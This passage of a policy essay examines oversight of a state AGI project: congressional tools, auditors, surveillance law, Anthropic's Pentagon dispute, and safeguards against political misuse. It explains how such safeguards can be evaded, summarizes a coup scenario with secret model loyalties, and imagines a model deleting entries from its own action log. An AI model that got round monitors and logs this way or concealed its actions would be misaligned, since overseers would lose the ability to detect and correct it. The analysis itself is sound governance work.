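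Alignment researchers also need access to the newest model, because methods that work on an older one may fail on a stronger one. This conflicts with security, since every extra person with access is one more person a spy could recruit. Mathur reports that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters. An unsigned proposal, *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, would have governments pay for separate firms that build safeguards and do no AGI development. This would remove the conflict of interest inside a laboratory, but the firms could end up working with outdated models. A better arrangement might keep the researchers inside the project's secure site, have the safety board employ them, and guarantee them a fixed number of weeks with each new model before anyone else uses it.

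Alignment research can also speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any work that does both as capability research. That would prevent the worst relabeling of capability research as safety work, but some of the most useful alignment research might have to compete with training runs for chips.

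*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes government incentives rather than a fixed share. It would first define when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. The incentives would begin only past that point, and would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is reasonable for private companies, which respond to taxes and subsidies. But a state project would have no profits to protect, and its director would be judging the danger while trying to win a race. A fixed minimum from the first day is safer for such a project, and the board could raise it as the models became more capable.

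## Oversight by the legislature and its auditors

Rules about money and computing power do little unless someone outside the project checks that it follows them. In the United States, that job falls mainly to Congress. A safety board would know more about the models, but the president, who cannot replace senators, could replace the board's members.

Congress has several tools for controlling a secret program. They differ most in what happens when Congress does nothing, which is common.

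| Tool | What Congress can do with it | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Set the project's purpose, limits and safety board by law | The charter stays in force |
| Yearly funding | Attach conditions, cut the money or refuse it | The money runs out, though Congress usually passes stopgap funding |
| Required reports | Make the project disclose certain facts on certain dates | Work continues, whether or not anyone reads them |
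| Closed hearings | Question officials in private, under oath | Work continues |
| Auditors | Send investigators into files and buildings | Auditors can start some inquiries themselves |
| Expiry date | End the project's legal authority on a fixed day | The project has to stop |

An expiry date is the only tool here that reliably makes the project's supporters win a vote to continue it, but it depends on lawmakers knowing what they are renewing. The National Security Agency's power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk is an example. Congress renewed the law behind it in 2011, when many members did not know about bulk collection. The administration had prepared a classified explanation for all members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the program in 2013. The law lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress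 revived it the next day with a ban on bulk collection.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, officials hid the Manhattan Project's money in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four congressional committees approved it on behalf of the rest of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this arrangement with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee as one of the most powerful in congressional history.

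Part of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power came from controlling legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent the same bill to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation.

The rest of the Joint Committee's influence came from information. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon's atomic work. The Joint Committee insisted on hearing about pending decisions so it could influence them. It had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten, and it set their pay itself. It also had far better access to information than other committees. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee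 for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were, and found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The access given to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes made nuclear weapons safer. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft under very light guard, in one case a single American soldier with a rifle. Their report to President Kennedy helped bring about the coded locks he ordered in 1962.

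More often the Joint Committee pushed the program to go faster. In a 1961 study that the Congressional Research Service draws on, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal described the committee's "positive sense of mission" as its essential feature. The committee urged a cautious commission to expand, ignored budget ceilings and played a large part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Some of its leading members came from states with big atomic sites, including New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Symington was shocked at how closely it worked with the commission, the Pentagon and Admiral Rickover. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

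The Joint Committee was therefore very good at getting information but bad at questioning whether the program should slow down. A committee for a state AGI project could easily have the same weakness, because its members would gain importance as the project grew. Fixed terms would help, as would letting the minority party hire its own experts and call its own witnesses, but these measures would do little if both parties wanted to win a race to AGI.

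The Joint Committee's legal powers only partly explain its influence. It was fairly passive until 1949, and it depended on executive officials being willing to share decisions. When Lewis Strauss chaired the commission in the 1950s, he withheld information, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential.

### Why one chamber can no longer say no

From 1951 the Joint Committee could also use the legislative veto, a procedure that let Congress block an executive decision without passing a law. For example, before the commission shared secret atomic data with another country, it had to put the plan before the Joint Committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. The Joint Committee rarely used its veto, because the commission usually gave way first.

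The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa. An immigration judge let him remain, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse the decision, as a statute allowed either chamber to do. The Court struck down that part of the statute by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House was legislating because its vote changed a person's legal rights. Under the Constitution, legislation has to pass both chambers and go to the president, who may veto it.

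A law that let the Senate alone stop a training run would fail for the same reason. Congress could still require the project to give notice and wait, but to forbid the run it would then have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

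Congress can avoid this problem by withholding the money for a step until both chambers vote to release it. In 1984 Congress set aside $1.5 billion for 21 MX nuclear missiles but barred the Pentagon from spending the money until both chambers had voted again the following spring. Both voted to release it, the House by only six votes. Under such a rule, either chamber can block the project by voting no or by not voting at all, and a veto would not help the president, who needs the law to get the money.

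This rule requires approval from Congress. It would suit a few large decisions, such as starting the first training run above a certain size. It would work badly if applied to every checkpoint, because Congress is slow and cannot hold a full public debate on a classified model. The MX votes also suggest that Congress tends to approve a weapon when a president calls it urgent.

### How Congress oversees secret programs now

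In the 1970s, Senate and House investigations exposed assassination plots and illegal spying by the intelligence agencies. Each chamber then created a permanent intelligence committee with a right to be kept "fully and currently informed", the wording used earlier for the Joint Committee. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the phrase may no longer have the same force. The intelligence committees lack the Joint Committee's monopoly on oversight, because other committees share the work and the appropriations committees control the money.

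Presidents have also found ways to tell only a few members of Congress. A 1980 law lets the president limit advance notice of especially sensitive covert actions to the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of both parties on the intelligence committees, eight members in all. The president may do this only in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital US interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). An even smaller group, the "Gang of Four", includes only the four intelligence committee leaders. Officials brief them without any written record, and nobody may take notes (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

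An AGI project would probably not count as covert action, which in law means secretly influencing events abroad. That may offer little protection against restricted notice to Congress. The Bush administration at first told only the Gang of Four about its warrantless surveillance program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. The Federation also reports that Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate that neither that program nor the CIA's detention program had been a covert action, so notice of them should not have been restricted.

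Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the members told about the surveillance, but he could do almost nothing with the information. In July 2003 he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could not consult his staff, and therefore could not evaluate the program. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. Legislators briefed on a new model in a group of eight would be in the same position, with a harder subject to understand. A charter for a state AGI project should rule out restricted briefings, or at least let each person briefed bring a technical adviser.

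The Pentagon's most protected work consists of special access programs, which only people on an approved list may know about. The defense secretary must report on them to the defense committees every year. A new program may not start until 30 days after the committees have received notice, but they don't have to approve it. The secretary can leave sensitive details out of the report, but must then give them to the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees, so again eight members are told. A similar law covers secret atomic defense programs at the Energy Department.

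The full Congress votes on funding for these programs without seeing most of the details, which are in classified annexes to the spending and defense bills. Members may read the annexes in a secure room but cannot discuss them in public.

A committee's access to information can also depend on its chair, so a rule that gives information only to the chair fails when the chair does not want to investigate. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had reached China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes his statement in a list of planned investigations.

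Thorough oversight is possible, but it takes years. Senate Intelligence Committee staff began a full investigation of the CIA's detention program in 2009 and read more than six million pages. They worked in a CIA building on a computer network the agency had set up. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. The committee published its summary that December, long after the detention program had ended. Overseers of an AGI project would need computers that the project does not control, and they would need to work much faster.

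### Inspectors general

Most large departments have an inspector general, who reports to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors general may start their own inquiries and see most records, but there are exceptions for secret work. For example, the defense secretary can forbid an audit that touches on intelligence or sensitive operational plans if necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, so Congress at least knows where to look, although the audit stays blocked.

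Inspectors general are also easy to dismiss. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them by email, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, the two departments most likely to house a state AGI project. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate them, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

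Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general like the one for Afghanistan, which would solve some of these problems. Congress created the Afghanistan office in 2008 to follow a single effort across several departments, so no department could claim that the money was someone else's responsibility. The law forbade officials at those departments to block its audits, and the office published reports every quarter. When the Pentagon stopped releasing figures on the strength of Afghan forces, the office disclosed in its reports that the figures were missing. But it could not compel cooperation. In 2022 it complained that the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were refusing to help with its review of the Afghan government's collapse.

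Such an office could find out whether a project had skipped a required test or spent the alignment reserve on guards, but its investigators would need different skills to judge the quality of a test. The president could still dismiss its head, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not prevent that.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that this removal power bars Congress from giving him power to carry out the laws. GAO can therefore investigate and advise independently of the president, but giving it the power to stop a training run under this arrangement would be unconstitutional.

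GAO has a legal right to agency records and may go to court to get them. But it cannot sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the White House can block other suits by certifying that disclosure would seriously harm the government's work. GAO has sued the executive branch for records only once, over Cheney's meetings with energy companies. A judge dismissed the case in 2002, and GAO did not appeal.

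How much the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could see would depend on which agency hosted the AGI project. GAO staff with security clearances have audited the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work for decades. If an intelligence agency hosted the project, GAO would need that agency's cooperation.

GAO's instructions also matter. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have it evaluate how federal agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that "unduly burden AI infrastructure", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An auditor with those instructions would mostly look for obstacles to AI. Forethought wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security work. GAO's undercover test of chatbots for Senator Hassan suggests it could already do some of this.

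### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the opposition leader, and Parliament appoints them. The committee chooses its own chair. In 2020 it picked Julian Lewis over Boris Johnson's preferred candidate, and Lewis's party briefly expelled him from its group in Parliament.

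Ministers can still withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister sees its reports before publication and can require cuts. The committee sent Johnson a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. In 2018 it closed an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. It has also complained that its small staff belongs to the Cabinet Office, which it partly oversees. The American committees have stronger powers because they write laws and hire their own staff. Britain does better in giving the whole committee the same information, rather than briefing only a smaller group on the most sensitive matters.

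### The proposals of 2026

Several lawmakers want a single committee for AI. On 29 September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* goes further and proposes a committee of both chambers. The think tank is mainly concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, and considers the threat urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A committee with that focus would be well placed to oversee a state AGI project, whose leaders would probably rely on automated research too.

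The main opponents are existing committees, which would lose part of their work. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to support a select committee, and one of them, Senator Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee in the House. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

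The same resistance stopped an earlier attempt to revive the joint committee. In 2004, the commission on the September 11 attacks suggested a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and Congress declined. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican aide said that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" and that one for intelligence would weaken oversight. Select committees often cannot write bills, and other committees can ignore those that can't. The Joint Committee's history suggests that a new panel would need the power to write bills, or at least a guaranteed say over the project's budget. It also suggests keeping a second committee involved, in case the new one starts promoting the project.

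Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that approves foreign intelligence wiretaps. The government would have to keep the logs itself, since its contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

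Software could alert congressional committee staff whenever an AI agent switched off a monitor or a job used more compute than the board had approved. The alerts would reach Congress without passing through the project's leaders, but there might be too many for the staff to review. If the project ran ten million agent sessions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the staff would receive 1,000 false alarms daily. They would need other AI systems to sort the alerts, and someone would have to check those systems too.

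Forethought is optimistic about this because AI systems "think out loud" and so leave records that people never would. That advantage may be shrinking, since AP reports that supporters of regulation see models doing more work on their own while revealing less of their internal reasoning. Records of what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, are more reliable evidence than its explanation of why it did so. The project's engineers would control the logging system, so outside auditors should be able to test it by planting suspicious activity and checking that it triggers an alert.

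### Whether lawmakers could judge a safety case

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write rules for the technology, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reported. Representative Maxwell Frost said at a House discussion in April that he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A House task force admitted in December 2024 that members and their staff have "varying levels of understanding of AI", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

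Congress used to get technical help from its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists and engineers from the 1970s until 1995, when the new Republican majority closed it to save about $20 million a year. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the office, as does Forethought. GAO has since built up a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

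The old office once dealt with a problem much like a safety case. President Reagan's missile defense plan depended on enormous software that nobody could test in a real nuclear war. In 1988 the office concluded that there was a significant probability of "catastrophic failure" the first time the system was used in combat. Its analysts had access to classified material, and the Pentagon kept part of the report secret, but Congress and the public got the main finding. This is good evidence that a legislature's own experts can assess a secret program independently. It is less clear that the report changed the outcome, since the program was already losing support and money.

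Congress would need few experts. If a state AGI project trained three major models a year and each had to pass four checkpoints, there would be 12 safety cases to review. Three specialists working full-time could review them all if each case took the team a month. The Joint Committee, by comparison, has 20 staff. Recruiting the specialists would be harder, because AI companies pay several times a congressional salary and security clearances can take many months. The specialists would also need time with the model itself, because a written safety case contains only the tests its authors chose to run.

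Lawmakers themselves could judge much of what matters without following the technical argument. They could ask which tests the board had ordered and whether the project ran them, who voted against the model and why, and whether the people who tested it had full access. A senator doesn't need to understand deception in neural networks to see that a project refused a three-week test that two board members wanted. Johnson's point about expertise also doesn't apply to the largest question in a safety case, which is how much risk to accept on the public's behalf, because developers have no special qualification to answer it.

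Oversight by the committee would work only if the board's dissenting opinions reached it directly and in full. If the project's director summarized them first, lawmakers would be judging the director's version. The charter could require the board to send the committee every safety case, with any dissents, on the day the board votes. It could also give the committee's own specialists the right to watch the tests.

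## Bans on domestic surveillance and political use

Even if Congress learned exactly how officials used an AGI system, that use might not be illegal. Some advocates of safety conditions therefore want explicit bans on using the system against the country's own citizens or the government's political opponents.

Surveillance is one job in which AI could replace people who might refuse an order. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to go through one person's messages, travel and bank records. Compiling files on 100,000 opponents would then take a million hours, or about a year's work for 500 analysts. Some of them would refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. If an AI system could compile each file for $5, the whole job would cost $500,000 and only a handful of people would need to know. Forethought warns that such cheap data processing could let leaders prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented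 scale.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey those leaders. This might happen even if nobody plans a coup. In one of the paper's examples, a military in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

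A developer could instead build a secret loyalty into a model. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Once AI systems do most AI research, an executive could tell one generation of models to pass a secret loyalty on to the next, until it reached systems the armed forces buy.

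The last route is exclusive access, in which a few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a takeover.

The paper's fictional example, set in a state AGI project, combines all three. The director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model, including those that control the army's drones. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. A ban aimed only at the president would not address this danger.

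Forethought's argument about coups assumes AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and two of the routes to a coup also require the government or armed forces to use it widely. Critics can object that armies are careful about what they deploy, but Forethought argues that competition would push them to hurry and that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Nobody can test the argument against experience. Mass surveillance needs much less capable AI, so it is the better reason to write rules now.

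Forethought wants governments to forbid partisan use of their AI, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also says developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and protect them from tampering, even by senior executives. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, and has more confidence in government oversight and in contract terms that software enforces.

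### What existing law covers

No single American statute bans mass surveillance, though several laws each cover part of it. The usual reply to calls for a ban is that the law already forbids the worst uses. In February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

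The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act does not apply to civilian agencies such as the FBI, so it would not cover a civilian AGI project. A military project could probably still analyze data for the police, because other statutes let the armed forces share information and equipment with them. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the Act in its use of troops in Los Angeles, but an appeals court put his order on hold.

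The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court before they wiretap someone inside the United States. The secret program that began in 2001 bypassed that court. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual orders. Agencies also collected Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. When Congress renewed the section for two years in 2024, the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The Act mainly limits how agencies acquire communications, and does much less to limit what they may use computers to infer from data they already have.

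Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most intelligence collection abroad. It limits what agencies may gather about Americans, but the agencies write the detailed rules, which need the attorney general's approval but not a court's. A president can change the order at any time. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department legal opinion that a president who departs from an executive order modifies or waives it rather than violating it.

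The largest gap concerns data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The NSA later confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Combining purchased data sets used to take a lot of skilled work, which limited the harm, but AI could do that work.

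The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official position to influence elections, but it exempts the president and vice president. The president decides the punishment for the most senior appointees. In 2019 the office that enforces the Act recommended that President Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, but he did not.

A 1998 tax law is a better model because it explicitly covers the president. Under that law, the president, the vice president and their staff commit a crime if they ask the tax authorities to audit a particular person. An AGI project's charter could copy this wording. Prosecuting the president would still be difficult, because the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts in *Trump v. United States* (2024). His staff could be prosecuted unless he pardoned them.

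### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to fill some of these gaps by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

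That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labeled a supply-chain risk, a designation that Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Anthropic as essential, which was inconsistent with labeling it a risk.

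Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. According to OpenAI, the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and it soon announced extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was a competitor with a grievance, but limits that refer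 back to existing law do have the same gaps as that law.

The courts have disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and again in her full decision of 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo. A day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

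The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the other law and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers risks from "any person", and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge did. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered the same episode and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused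 a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. The government needed to win only one of the two cases (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

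### What a vendor's contract can and cannot do

Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument is convincing for ordinary military operations, since voters did not choose Anthropic's executives. It is weaker for surveillance of the voters themselves, because a government that watches its opponents can damage the elections that give it authority.

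Anthropic's limits were also weak in practice. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or shut the model down. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. Hegseth told the company that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use FASCSA against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

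Still, Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, and the lawsuit produced a public record of it. A government laboratory would have no supplier that could refuse. If the government instead used the Defense Production Act to direct private companies, it could try to override their terms, as Hegseth threatened to do.

A researcher who left Google DeepMind has published a framework meant to make contract limits harder to evade. It would commit an AI company to two standards for government customers who can use force, detain people or spy on them. First, a person must make a real judgment before any system that uses the company's AI attacks a target. Second, the AI may not be used to profile individuals from bulk data unless they are already suspects for reasons specific to them. Purchased data counts as bulk data, and profiling anyone in the United States would require a judge's order.

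The company would supply models for sensitive work only where it could monitor them and suspend service within 72 hours. Customers with disconnected networks would get narrower models, without targeting or profiling abilities, on licenses that expire after a year.

A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against the standards. At least four would come from AI research, two from the team that serves government customers, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer or ethicist. The body would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before it is signed, and could take ten more. If it did nothing in that time, the contract could go ahead. But if the body had fewer than four members, new sensitive contracts would have to wait, which removes management's reason to leave seats empty.

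The review body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule it by giving written reasons, and all AI staff would receive a yearly report of how often this had happened. To abolish the body, management would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings during that time. A state project could adopt the notice period and the count of overrides. The framework's main weakness in the Pentagon's case is that the customer could refuse to sign, as its author expected.

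### One order and three safeguards

A ban could also be built into the AI system itself, so that it would refuse if an official at the project ordered it to list everyone who gave money to the opposition party in the past four years, with their home addresses, employers and any unpaid taxes.

A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that an FBI analyst had searched Section 702 data for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The analyst justified the search by saying that foreigners might be trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms met the legal standard.

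Law-following AI is a proposal to train models to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues, who developed the idea, call models that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". A law-following model would have good grounds to refuse a federal agency's order to compile a list of political donors, because the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights.

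But the Act has an exception for authorized law enforcement, so the official could call the list an investigation into illegal foreign donations. Federal election authorities publish the names of people who give more than $200. The official could have one copy of the model download those names and another match an unlabeled list of people against tax records, so that neither request would look political on its own.

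If the model still objected, the official could show it a memo from government lawyers approving the search. Accepting such memos would let the president's own lawyers define the ban. But if the model rejected them, it would be overruling the government on questions that courts normally decide, and it might also refuse a real investigator looking for illegal donations. Forethought suggests a narrower rule that models must not help undermine the constitutional order. This rule would be easier to defend but would probably not stop the donor-list search.

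If sensitive jobs required approval by several people, the system would not run one until, for example, three people had authorized it with separate digital keys. For the donor list, one of them could be a judge, who would ask why the project needed to link political donations to tax records. The safeguard fails if nobody labels the job as sensitive, and an official could avoid that label by calling it "fraud screening". It also fails if all three approvers owe their jobs to the person who wants the list. Reviewing 200 requests a day at five minutes each would take each approver almost 17 hours, so they would soon be approving requests without reading them.

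The FBI's experience suggests that modest versions of these controls can work. It began requiring a lawyer's approval for searches of 100 or more terms at once, and it changed its software so that searches included Section 702 data only if analysts chose to include it, rather than by default. Its searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90 percent between 2021 and 2022, although one large hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 figure. The Pentagon would probably resist outside approvers. One of its complaints about Anthropic was that the company had allegedly wanted officials to call for permission in real time before making an exception to the company's limits.

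Tamper-evident logs would record the order, who gave it and which data the system used. Each entry would include a short code calculated from its own contents and the code of the entry before it. If someone altered the entry about the donors, its code would no longer match, and neither would any code after it. The project could hide the change by recalculating the codes, so an outside body would need to receive the latest code every hour or so.

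Logs don't stop the official from getting the list. They help only if someone, such as a congressional committee's staff, reads them, and by then the list might have been in use for months. A valid chain of codes proves that nobody changed the record, but the record could still be incomplete, because the official could run a copy of the model on a machine that keeps no log.

### The project can retrain the model

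All three safeguards assume that the project's staff use the approved model on the approved machines. But a state AGI project would hold the weights, the files that make up the trained model, so it could train the model further. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safety limits from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter this way, but a government with its own copy could keep training it until it stopped refusing requests.

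Nor could a law simply forbid such changes, because some officials, such as public health researchers who study dangerous diseases, have good reasons to want a model with fewer refusals. A private supplier that trained its model to refuse certain orders might give the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude it. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. The safest course would be for Congress itself to require the refusals.

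The safety board could then review any retraining that affects refusals. It could keep a digital fingerprint of each approved model, a code that changes if the weights do, and check it against the version in use. Its inspectors could also give the working system unannounced test orders like the donor list. Engineers who wanted to cheat might still show the inspectors one copy and run another. Congress could make it a crime to use an unapproved version, which would give those engineers a strong reason to refuse. This deterrent would work only while the project still needed human engineers to do the retraining.

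## Ways for staff to object and report danger

Engineers are more likely to refuse an illegal order, or to report a dangerous model, if they know who will listen and can expect to keep their jobs.

Suppose an engineer in a state AGI project notices that in 3 of 400 test runs a new model deleted entries from the log of its own actions. Her manager thinks it is a harmless bug. She could object inside the project, through a procedure that requires someone more senior to answer her. She could report to an inspector general or to Congress, whose staff may have clearances but don't work for the project. Or she could tell the public, which would probably be a crime if the information were classified. The right to halt a training run would give her a few hours, but she would still need one of these channels to settle the question.

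### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure

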